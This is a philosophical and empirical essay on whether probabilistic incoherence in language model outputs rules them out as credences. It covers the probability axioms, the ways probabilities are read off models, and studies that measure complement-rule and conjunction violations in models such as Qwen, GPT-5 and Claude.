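# Whether probabilistic incoherence disqualifies language model outputs as credences

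## Credences, the probability axioms and the argument from incoherence

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Researchers evaluating these models often want to know how confident a model is in an answer, as well as whether the answer is right. So they extract a number between 0 and 1 for a claim, for instance by asking the model for a percentage, and treat it as the model's degree of belief. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers generally mean this literally, not as shorthand for facts about word prediction.

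The numbers a language model assigns to claims are sometimes inconsistent. A model may give 0.7 to the claim that a certain bridge opened before 1900 and 0.6 to the claim that it did not. Exactly one of these is true, so by the rules of probability the numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. One could conclude that such numbers are not degrees of belief at all, or that they are bad ones. Which conclusion is right depends on what a degree of belief is and in what sense it must obey the rules of probability.

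### What a credence is

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a *credence*, and usually write it as a number from 0 (complete confidence that the proposition is false) to 1 (complete confidence that it is true). A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Michael Titelbaum shows why degrees are useful with the example of a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. If we recorded only that she believes both propositions, we would miss this difference in her confidence.

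A credence of 0.9 in rain is different from the belief that the chance of rain is 0.9. The credence is a high degree of confidence that it will rain, while the belief is about a different proposition, one about chances, and can be held firmly or barely at all. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or a coin with two tails. A person who knows the set-up but hasn't seen the result knows that the chance of heads on the next toss is now either 0 or 1, yet their sensible credence in heads is 0.5. So a person can have a credence of 0.5 in a claim while being certain that its chance is not 0.5. Titelbaum adds, in his chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), that children seem able to be more or less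 confident of things before they have any concept of probability.

On the standard view, the number is part of the attitude, not of what the person believes. Buchanan and Dogramaci themselves disagree. They hold that a credence is a belief about *evidential* probability (how well the evidence supports a claim), not about physical chance. This disagreement matters less to the present question than one might expect. If they are right, someone with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 has two ordinary beliefs that cannot both be true, as people often do.

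### The axioms and what follows from them

Take a finite stock of propositions, together with everything one can build from them using "not", "and" and "or". Write c(A) for the number that goes with A. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave the standard axioms in 1933:

- *Non-negativity*: c(A) is never below 0.
- *Normality*: c(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining".
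- *Additivity*: if A and B cannot both be true, then c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B).

A function that satisfies all three is a probability function. A set of numbers is *coherent* if it agrees with at least one probability function. The definition covers incomplete sets because we can only elicit a few numbers from a person or a machine, never a complete function. We can test such a set mechanically. We list the possibilities (up to four for two propositions A and B) and give each a weight of 0 or more so that the weights sum to 1. The number for a proposition is then the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. If some choice of weights reproduces the numbers in the set, they are coherent.

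The bridge example breaks the *complement rule*, c(not-A) = 1 − c(A), which Wolfgang Schwarz proves in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so by normality its credence is 1. A and not-A cannot both be true, so by additivity the credence in their disjunction is c(A) + c(not-A). The two credences must therefore sum to 1. In the example they are 0.7 and 0.6, so additivity would give the disjunction a credence of 1.3, while normality requires 1.

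Under the *conjunction rule*, "A and B" may not get a higher number than A. Logically equivalent propositions must get the same number (this also follows from the axioms), and A is equivalent to "A and B, or A and not-B". Those two options exclude each other, so c(A) = c(A and B) + c(A and not-B). Since c(A and not-B) cannot be negative, c(A) is at least as large as c(A and B). Giving 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to rain and wind tomorrow breaks the rule. More generally, no proposition may get a higher number than any proposition it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Titelbaum gives the real example of a journalist who predicted in 2014 that the Wu-Tang album would come out and that it would be incredible, and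 who admitted to being, illogically, surer of the second.

The *law of total probability* needs one more notion, the conditional credence c(A | B), which is the credence in A on the supposition that B. The usual formula sets it equal to c(A and B) divided by c(B), provided c(B) is above 0. Multiplying out and putting the result into the equation of the last paragraph gives

c(A) = c(A | B) × c(B) + c(A | not-B) × c(not-B).

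Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in rain, 0.8 in the picnic being cancelled if it rains and 0.4 in it being cancelled if it stays dry. By the law of total probability, their credence in cancellation should be (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6, so a credence of 0.75 would violate the law. Some philosophers treat the ratio formula for conditional credence as a definition, so the fault must lie in the credences for the conjunctions. Others treat conditional credences as attitudes in their own right, so a person can also err by having a conditional credence that does not match the ratio.

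Credences can pass a few of these checks and still be incoherent. For example, suppose the credences are 0.7 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.3 in "A and B". The conjunction gets less than either part, and there are no negations to check. But the axioms also require c(A or B) to equal c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B), which is 1.1 here, above the maximum of 1.

*Probabilism* is the view that a rational agent's credences are coherent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, it is a thesis about how credences ought to be, not how they are.

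### The disqualification argument

The case for throwing out the model's numbers altogether runs like this:

1. A set of numbers assigned to propositions can be a set of credences only if it is coherent.
2. The numbers that a language model's outputs yield are not coherent.
3. So those numbers are not credences.

The argument is valid, and for the pair 0.7 and 0.6 premise 2 is plain arithmetic. There are three places to push back.

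One is the word "only" in premise 1, which does not follow from probabilism. In chess, the rule that bishops move diagonally is *constitutive*, so someone who routinely ignores it is not playing chess. The advice to castle early is *normative*, a standard that players can fall short of while still playing chess. Premise 1 treats coherence as constitutive of having credences, whereas most defenders of probabilism treat it as a norm, though one with much more authority than the advice about castling. The best-known arguments for probabilism seem to presuppose that incoherent credences can exist, since they are meant to show what is wrong with having them: that they expose the agent to a Dutch book (a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose whatever happens), or that some coherent alternative is closer to the truth in every possible case.

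Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, take the normative side for language models. They define a model's credence through the probability that it assents when asked whether something is so, and they deliberately leave the complement rule out of the definition. On their account, breaking the rule counts against a model's rationality but doesn't prevent it from having credences. They distinguish being *irrational*, which is failing a standard that applies, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, from being *arational*, which is not being the sort of thing the standard applies to, such as a toaster.

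Hofweber and colleagues judge incoherence differently depending on how a model was trained. If a model is trained only to predict text, it should match that text, and people write contradictory things. If the text is contradictory enough, a model that has learned it properly may put both a claim and its negation above 0.5 without making an error. They doubt that such a model has beliefs at all, because its internal states do not have truth as their standard of correctness, but this doubt does not depend on its incoherence. They think probabilism applies to models with further training that rewards truthful answers much as it does to people.

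None of this refutes premise 1. Titelbaum mentions philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Jaegwon Kim, who hold that certain norms are part of what it is to have an attitude, so that one cannot say what an attitude is separately from what it ought to be. The axioms also may not all have the same status. In *Probabilism*, the next chapter of his textbook, Schwarz suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is a convention of measurement, so that believing something to degree 7 is senseless and not merely irrational. Normality and additivity look to him like substantive demands, because we can at least seem to imagine an agent who violates them. But he adds that it is unclear what we are imagining until we have said what a degree of belief is.

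A second objection concerns the size of the violation. If premise 1 demands exact coherence, a model that assigns 0.70 to a claim and 0.31 to its negation is disqualified just as surely as one that assigns 0.7 and 0.6. This standard would also disqualify people, because normality requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those too long for anybody to check. Schwarz leaves his readers with the question whether the whole framework therefore fails to fit ordinary agents. A theory on which no human being has ever had a credence is probably wrong about what credences are. Even constitutive rules can tolerate some violations. Two club players who overlook an illegal move have still played a game of chess. A defender of the argument will therefore want to require only some degree of coherence. Premise 2 must then specify how incoherent the model's outputs are, and the defender must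 say how much incoherence is too much.

The outputs 0.7 and 0.6 may not reflect the model's credences, which could be coherent. Suppose its credences are 0.55 and 0.45, and the method of questioning adds 0.15 to the probability of "yes" whatever the question. The outputs would then be 0.70 and 0.60. Keeling and Street note that models can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", which ask the same thing. They conclude that the usual methods may fail to track a model's credences even if it has some. If the method is at fault, 0.7 and 0.6 are indeed not the model's credences, but it doesn't follow that the model has none. However, anyone who blames the method for every incoherent output can hardly trust it when the outputs happen to add up to 1.

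### Coherence is not accuracy or calibration

People confuse coherence with two other virtues of credences. *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. *Calibration* is a match between credences and frequencies, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the claims given a credence of 0.8 are true. Credences can have any one of these three virtues without the other two.

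Someone who assigns credence 0.9 to each of twenty falsehoods about history and 0.1 to each negation is coherent, with each pair summing to 1, but is far from the truth and badly calibrated. Evidence may not correct this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that a coherent reasoner can start from credences such that seeing a hundred ravens, all black, makes the reasoner *less* confident that the next one will be black.

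Suppose someone gives 0.9 to each of twenty truths and 0.2 to each of their negations. This person is incoherent, because each pair sums to 1.1. They are also miscalibrated, because all the claims at 0.9 are true when only nine in ten should be. But their numbers are close to the truth, and much closer than those of a coherent person who gives 0.5 to everything.

A confused logic student who assigns 0.5 to every logical truth in the textbook and 0.5 to the negation of each would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of those claims are true. But the student would violate normality, which requires probability 1 for every logical truth, and the assigned probabilities would not distinguish logical truths from their negations. Keeling and Street quote a warning from the machine learning researcher Stephanie Lin and her colleagues that a model could also be calibrated by imitating a calibrated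 person, without the numbers expressing any confidence of its own.

Coherence is just as easy to achieve. A device that prints 0.5 for every sentence always satisfies the complement rule and the conjunction rule, and it is calibrated if the tester always enters each claim along with its negation. It wrongly gives logical truths 0.5 instead of 1, but a short program can avoid this error by listing the possibilities for some finite stock of propositions, weighting them equally, and printing the total weight of those in which the sentence is true. The program's numbers obey all the axioms, yet hardly anyone would say that it is undecided about the bridge. Its numbers do not respond to evidence about the bridge or guide anything it does, and on the view Titelbaum reports as now usual, a credence is a state with many connections to behaviour and to other attitudes.

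A defender of premise 1 can accept this, since a condition may be necessary without being sufficient. But they then need to say what the other conditions are, and a model that gives 0.7 and 0.6 could meet more of them than the program does.

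## How a probability is read off a language model

Premise 2 of the disqualification argument is about the numbers that a model's outputs yield. But a language model has no output reserved for credences, so researchers compute these numbers from something else it produces, using a procedure called a *readout*. Several readouts are in use, and they can give different numbers for the same model and the same claim. Some always return coherent numbers, whatever the model is like.

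### Why coherence over tokens is not coherence over claims

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the network computes a score x for every token in its vocabulary, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token k is

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / (e^(x_1 / T) + e^(x_2 / T) + … + e^(x_N / T)),

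where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the *temperature*, a number that the user sets. The exponentials are all positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. So after any prompt the next-token probabilities satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms. They do so for events such as "the next token is *Yes*" and "the next token is *Yes* or *No*". This owes nothing to training, since a network with random weights would satisfy the axioms just as well.

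To get probabilities for a claim and its negation, however, a researcher sends two prompts, perhaps "Did the bridge open before 1900?" and "Is it true that the bridge did not open before 1900?". The model might give 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" after the first, and 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no" after the second. Each distribution sums to 1, but the two "yes" probabilities, which are read as the probabilities of the claim and its negation, sum to 1.3. This doesn't violate the probability axioms, because the two numbers are conditional on different texts. In the same way, the probability of rain given that today is Monday puts no limit on the probability of rain given that today is Tuesday. The two "yes" probabilities will sum to 1 only if the network has learned to treat the two questions as being about the same fact.

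### Three readouts

Keeling and Street sort the methods in use into three groups. In the simplest, a researcher asks the model a question such as "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and takes the number in the reply. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, test the coherence of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B partly in this way. They ask it for a probability of "yes" and a probability of "no" in a fixed format, then divide each by the sum of the two. Keeling and Street object that the model generates its reply by sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, so 75% is only one of several replies it could have given. Asking many times helps somewhat. If 95% is the most common reply in a hundred trials and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, it is at least clear which number to record.

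A second readout is based on how often the model gives an answer, not on the probability it states. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 independent trials, the readout for the claim that Fincher directed the film is 0.95. If it answers "David Fincher" in only 40 and names Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola in the rest, the readout is 0.4. Counting introduces sampling error. A model that answers "yes" to a claim with probability 0.7 and "yes" to its negation with probability 0.3 is coherent, but with 100 trials of each question, the sum of the two observed frequencies will still differ from 1 by about 0.05 on average.

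The counts also depend on the user's settings. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". At temperature 0.5 the same scores give about 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. Top-p sampling, another common setting, keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only "yes" remains, so the model answers "yes" every time. Keeling and Street point out that a credence, if the model has one, should reside in its weights and not in the user's settings. They suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and turning off truncation. They think this removes the distortion, but they still find no positive account of why the spread of answers should track a credence.

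With those settings, the frequencies of one-token answers converge on the token probabilities, which are the third readout. The researcher writes "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or False?" and looks up the probability of "True" without sampling anything. Counting sampled answers is still useful when a company doesn't release token probabilities. Li and colleagues take the hundred most likely next tokens and add up the probabilities of those that read "yes", ignoring spaces and capitals. They do the same for "no", then divide the "yes" total by the sum of both totals. On their questions, this readout and the stated probability break the complement rule in opposite directions.

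### Bridge principles

Token probabilities belong to tokens and credences belong to propositions. Getting from one to the other takes what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle, and they try three. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" a model distributes its probability like this:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | 0.10 |
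| "No" and its equivalents | 0.20 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
| "unsure" | 0.03 |
| "triangle", "Basingstoke" and other irrelevant tokens | 0.05 |

The *simple* bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of the token "Yes", here 0.50. Keeling and Street reject it because it leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which affirm the claim just as well.

Under the *additive* principle, we sum the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens and get 0.60. The denials sum to only 0.20, so the two together come to 0.80 rather than 1. Part of the shortfall is due to words like "Basingstoke", which have no bearing on who directed the film.

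The *normalised* principle divides the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals, which gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. It drops "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the claim, but it also drops "probably" and "unsure", which do. Putting them back is hard because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence, and the 0.12 attached to it is a second number on a different scale. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, 0.70 for "yes" and 0.12 for "probably" into a single credence.

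Even if the problem of hedges were solved, the probability read off the model would still depend on the wording of the prompt. Keeling and Street object that a principle tying the credence to one prompt arbitrarily favours one wording over the others.

The hedging objection is sound in principle, but the effect is often small in practice. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the tokens for the permitted answers had a median share of 0.968 of the total probability before rescaling. In a case like that, dividing the remainder between the answers in any way would change the result by at most about 0.03. But when the question asked whether one of two labels applied, the answer tokens had less than 0.8 of the probability in almost 30 per cent of cases. The objection about wording is different because there is no similar limit on how much a change in wording can move the result.

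### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic. Their *Minimal Assent Connection* starts from the prompt "Is it the case that p?". The assent probability, as(p), is the total probability of every continuation that affirms p, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". The dissent probability, ds(p), is the same total for denials. The model's credence in p is then

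cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The calculation leaves out answers that neither affirm nor deny, such as a refusal to discuss the matter. Nobody can list every affirmation, so for practical purposes Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no". They prefer a definition that applies to any model as it stands, so they don't force the model to choose between those two words. A forced choice changes either the model or the text it is continuing.

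This extends the normalised principle from single tokens to whole answers, so it again raises the question of how to treat hedges. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude them. They hold that a model ought to produce "I am certain that p" only if its credence in p is very high. Testing whether a model meets this standard requires determining its credence independently of its hedges. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half as assent.

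That is a good reason to keep hedges from setting the number, but a weaker reason to think that what remains is the credence. Imagine a model that gives 0.02 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and 0.97 to "probably not". Because the definition counts only "yes" and "no", it assigns the model a credence of 0.67 in the claim, although nearly all the model's replies would lean towards "no". It seems more natural to conclude that the definition is wrong here than that the model is two-thirds confident and hedges very badly. The definition also fixes one wording of the question, "Is it the case that p?", without any argument that it is better than the alternatives. Hofweber and colleagues restrict their account to *revealed* belief, because it would fail for a model that had learned to answer contrary to what it believes.

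### When this readout obeys the complement rule

Write a and d for the assent and dissent probabilities of p, and a′ and d′ for those of not-p. The complement rule requires

a / (a + d) + a′ / (a′ + d′) = 1.

Subtracting the first fraction from both sides gives a′ / (a′ + d′) = d / (a + d). Cross-multiplying gives a′a + a′d = da′ + dd′, and the middle terms cancel:

a × a′ = d × d′, or equally (a / d) × (a′ / d′) = 1,

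provided neither d nor d′ is 0. So the odds of assent for p and for not-p must be reciprocal. If the model is three times as likely to assent to p as to dissent from it, it must be three times as likely to dissent from not-p as to assent to it. By design, nothing in the definition makes this happen.

The credences in p and not-p need not sum to 1 even if the model assents to not-p exactly as strongly as it dissents from p, so that a′ = d. Let as(p) be 0.6, and let as(not-p), ds(p) and ds(not-p) all be 0.3. Then cr(p) = 0.6 / 0.9, about 0.67, and cr(not-p) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the sum is about 1.17. This happens because other answers get 0.1 of the probability after the first prompt and 0.4 after the second, so the readout rescales the two by different amounts. When a′ = d and both are above 0, the condition a × a′ = d × d′ reduces to a = d′, which means that dissent from not-p must also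 match assent to p. Here they are 0.3 and 0.6. The credences can also sum to 1 when a′ and d differ. If we keep the values for p but the model assents to not-p with probability 0.2 and dissents with 0.4, the credences are two-thirds and one-third.

By the same formula, if only one "yes" token and one "no" token count, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds of assent to the power 1/T. Reciprocal odds stay reciprocal, so temperature does not affect whether a pair of credences obeys the rule, but it does change the size of any violation. Credences of 0.7 and 0.6 at temperature 1 become about 0.84 and 0.69 at temperature 0.5, and their sum rises from 1.3 to about 1.54. At temperature 2 they sum to about 1.15, and the sum approaches 1 as the temperature rises further, but only because every credence approaches 0.5. A reported amount of incoherence therefore means little without the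 temperature.

### Coherence that the readout supplies

Some readouts can't violate the probability axioms. Li and colleagues use items with three labels of which exactly one applies, such as whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. When they ask which label applies in a single multiple-choice question, they divide the probability of each option letter by the total for all three. The results cannot be negative and must sum to 1. If one then defines the number for "entails or contradicts" as the sum of the numbers for "entails" and "contradicts", the whole set is a probability function. Li and colleagues call the choice question "coherent by construction".

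Counting the answers to one open question has the same effect, because the shares for Fincher, Tarantino and Coppola cannot add up to more than 1. Asking about p alone and treating the share of "no" as the credence in not-p also has this effect. A researcher who already has an incoherent pair can divide each number by their sum, so the bridge numbers 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.7 / 1.3 and 0.6 / 1.3, or roughly 0.54 and 0.46.

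Dividing by the sum makes any list of positive numbers coherent, even one from a random number generator. Because this result is guaranteed, it is no evidence that the model has coherent credences, so normalising cannot answer the disqualification argument. In Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the token probabilities from separate yes/no questions about the labels differed from the choice probabilities by 0.131 on average, and still by 0.085 after rescaling made both sets sum to 1. Both rescaled sets were coherent, but at most one of them could be the model's credences.

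The guarantee also applies only within a single question. Suppose a model is asked when the bridge opened. When the options are "before 1900" and "1900 or later", it gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. When the options are "before 1850", "1850 to 1899" and "1900 or later", it gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Each set of probabilities sums to 1, but together they put the probability that the bridge opened before 1900 at both 0.7 and 0.5. To test a model for coherence, a researcher therefore has to ask about related claims in separate questions and leave the resulting probabilities unadjusted.

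### Probabilities of answers and probabilities of events

Every readout that uses token probabilities assumes that the probability of an answer is related to how likely the model takes the answer to be true. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue against this assumption in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They use the example of a biased coin, say one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and distinguish three distributions over "heads" and "tails", each right for some task.

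If the task is to continue a text as people would write it, the right probabilities are the frequencies in writing, which can be far from the facts. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. If the task is to predict the toss of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the model should answer "heads" every time. It will then be right in 70 per cent of cases, whereas answering "heads" only 70 per cent of the time would make it right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent. If the task is to give the probability of heads, the answer is 0.7. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney and Wails, 2025) likewise separates a model's certainty about its output from the probability of the event.

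Pretraining on text pushes a model towards the first distribution. Later training that rewards good answers pushes it towards the second, although developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state. Neither distribution gives 0.7, except by luck or with unusually faithful training data. Researchers often call models overconfident when their token probabilities exceed their rate of correct answers. Wagner and Abend consider this a category error, because the two were never supposed to match.

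If they are right, a token readout could make a coherent state look incoherent. For example, a model might have a credence of one-third in each of three evenly matched horses winning a race. If someone asks about each horse in turn whether it will win, the most accurate answer is "no" all three times. A model trained thoroughly for accuracy would give "yes" a probability near 0 each time, so the three readouts would sum to about 0 instead of 1. For a claim and its negation, such a model would give about 1 and 0, which is coherent however unsure the model is. Actual models don't favor the likeliest answer this strongly, but a token readout can still hide incoherence as well as make coherent credences look incoherent.

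Wagner and Abend recommend *second-order prediction*, in which the model outputs the probability as part of its answer. The accurate reply to "How likely is heads?" is 0.7, so making the model more accurate no longer drives the number to 1. In the abstract in the ICML listing, under the heading *Position*, they call this the only theoretically sound method, though the full text makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though better than token-based ones, and that nothing forces them to obey the axioms, so somebody has to check. They regard these as shortcomings of current models that further training can reduce, but they think the token method targets the wrong quantity.

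Their argument is a strong one against reading a token probability directly as a credence. It gives less support to treating the probability the model states as a credence, because they assume that the model has an estimate and reports it faithfully. The model may only be imitating the way people state their confidence.

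## How far language models' probabilities depart from the axioms

When a researcher asks a language model about related claims in separate questions, nothing in the procedure makes its probabilities consistent, and they usually aren't quite. How far they depart from the axioms depends on the model, the method of reading out its probabilities, and which consequence of the axioms the researcher tests. One model departs from the complement rule by 0.29 on average with one readout method and by 0.12 with another. The best recent models are off by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a test that looks harder.

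### Human-like deviations in early models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025 (rainy, cold), and half concerned politics and society (Britain has left the EU, Greece has left the EU). For each pair they asked separately for the probability of A, of B, of "A and B", of "A or B" and of combinations with a negation. They then combined the answers into eight sums that come to zero under every probability function. Two of them are

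c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B) − c(A or B)

and

c(A) + c(B and not-A) − c(A or B).

None of the four models was coherent, and their deviations followed a pattern that psychologists have also found in people. When calculated from people's answers, sums like the first, which add as many terms as they subtract, come to roughly zero. Sums like the second, which add one more term than they subtract, are positive, and sums that add two more are about twice as large.

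A device that prints 0.5 for everything shows the same pattern in an extreme form. It scores 0 on the first sum, 0.5 on the second, and 1 on any sum with three added terms and one subtracted. Answers pulled only part of the way towards 0.5 produce smaller deviations of the same shape, and Zhu and Griffiths explain the models' answers by a pull of this kind. A score of zero on the first sum is therefore weak evidence of coherence, since even the constant device achieves it. The complement rule can also hold despite such a pull. If a model's underlying numbers for a claim and its negation are 0.9 and 0.1, and both are pulled halfway to 0.5, the results are 0.7 and 0.3, which still sum to 1.

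Zhu and Griffiths also sent each prompt five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their mean was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Human answers show the same pattern. This variation alone can push a sum away from 1, so it affects measurements of incoherence. The larger model in each family varied less and came closer to coherence, though neither was fully coherent.

These models are now several generations old. Ku, Campbell and colleagues, including Zhu and Griffiths, caution in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that a bad result may reflect the phrasing of a query or the evaluation method rather than a lack of ability. Later studies have more controls for these factors.

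### The complement rule

Li and colleagues (preprint, September 2026) ran one of the more careful tests, using 160 items that each have exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 items, the model judges whether the relation between two sentences is entailment, contradiction or neutral. In the other 60, it reads passages from biomedical research and judges whether they support the answer yes, the answer no, or neither. For each label, the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" in separate requests, which makes 480 pairs of questions.

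One study compared two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

| Readout | Mean distance of the sum from 1 | Mean of the sum minus 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 |
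| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 |

Here "yes" to both means that both numbers were above 0.5, and "no" to both means that both were below it. The 0.7 and 0.6 in the bridge example sum to 0.3 more than 1, which is about the average size of error for the first-token readout, but most first-token pairs sum to less than 1. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation. For the label "entailment", it gave an average of 0.11 to the claim that the label applies and only 0.42 to the claim that it doesn't.

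Jev's violations are larger when it is uncertain, averaging 0.142 where its answer about the label is close to 0.5 and 0.018 where the answer is close to 0 or 1. Qwen's first-token violations are about as large where the model is confident (0.272) as where it is not (0.296). Qwen often gave almost no probability to a label and then failed to give a high probability to the statement that the label doesn't apply. It did best on the labels where "not X" amounts to a double negative, such as "not contradiction", so double negatives don't explain these violations.

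The figure of 0.122 for stated probabilities is an average over many pairs that sum to 1 or close to it and a smaller number that miss by a lot. Seventy per cent of the stated probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05, and when a model gives one of these to a claim and the other to its negation, the sum is exactly 1. Only 12 per cent of the pairs had sums that differed from 1 by more than 0.1, against 19 per cent for Jev.

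Li and colleagues sent every question to Jev twice to see how much of its violation of the axioms was random variation. A coherent system with the same variation would show an average violation of 0.013, so Jev's 0.064 is about five times what random variation alone would produce. Jev's errors also grow when there are more than two possibilities. When asked separately about each of three labels, Jev gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. The average probability for a label was 0.380, which is 0.047 above the one-in-three rate at which a label is right, and adding up three labels triples that excess. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71.

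This experiment had no control for rewording. The researchers did describe the complement of a label in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", and Jev's numbers for the two differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its violation of the complement rule. Some of the apparent failure with negation could therefore be sensitivity to any change of words. Qwen also ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so its results may not carry over to a model that reasons before it answers.

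Li and colleagues cite a study with a much better result, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills's *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026). It reused a task that other psychologists had given to 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant made 78 judgements of how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states, alone and in combination. The participants' answers broke the complement rule even though the questions about both candidates came close together. Imannezhad and colleagues gave the task to GPT-5 under 553 profiles, each matched to a participant's age, gender, education and region, and found that its answers satisfied the rule almost perfectly.

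That is good evidence that a language model's stated probabilities can obey the complement rule on some subject. It is less clear whose probabilities they are, since the researchers asked the model to take on a profile. The result also does not hold for every question put to GPT models. In *OptimismBench*, a preprint from July, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios with no stated probabilities, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of its negation. The two answers from GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5, summed to 110 per cent on average. The average sum was about 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 117 for GLM-4.7-Flash, the worst of the 16. Every model's average differed from 100 by more than chance would explain.

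Cho and Koshiyama present this as a measure of optimism. If a model gives a good outcome s per cent and its negation t per cent, their score is s − (100 − t), and a positive score counts as optimistic. But this equals s + t − 100, the signed violation of the complement rule, which stays the same if s and t are swapped. The score therefore cannot distinguish optimism from a habit of overrating whatever outcome the question mentions. In one set of runs, GPT-5.4-mini gave good outcomes 57 per cent on average and bad ones 56. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in the average score, so GPT-5.4's average miss, ignoring sign, must be at least 10 points, which is more than Jev's, though on different questions.

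The two studies of GPT models differ in model version, subject and use of profiles, so it is unclear which difference matters. An election with two serious candidates may make it obvious that their probabilities should sum to about 1.

### Conjunctions and accumulating evidence

Psychologists distinguish a *single* conjunction fallacy, in which "A and B" is rated more probable than one of its parts, from a *double* one, in which it is rated more probable than both. The people in the election study committed both kinds. GPT-5 committed only the less severe single kind, and the same held for the opposite mistake of rating "A or B" less probable than one of its parts.

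Cho and Koshiyama tested the rule on five models with 50 English items. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never violated it. Claude Haiku 4.5 violated it in 5 per cent of checks and Mistral Large in 10 per cent. They repeated the test on three models in nine more languages, and the results changed little. Sonnet had no violations except in Japanese (5 per cent), and Haiku's rate reached 15 per cent in Chinese. Each language had only ten sets of questions, so a model that breaks the rule a few per cent of the time could easily show no violations.

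The related rule that a claim should not get a higher probability than anything it entails held less well in Li and colleagues' experiment. For example, if the label is "neutral", then it isn't "contradiction", so "neutral" should not get a higher probability than "not contradiction". Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8 per cent of checks, and Qwen's first-token readout did so in 15 per cent.

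The most frequent failures in *OptimismBench* came from a test that Cho and Koshiyama call dose-response monotonicity. Each scenario has four versions with increasing evidence pointing the same way, and the probability should move steadily in that direction. A model fails, for example, if it gives a student a lower probability of passing after five good practice exams than after three. The five models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 28 to 33 per cent of the English comparisons, and the rate for Gemini Flash 3 rose to 47 per cent in Japanese.

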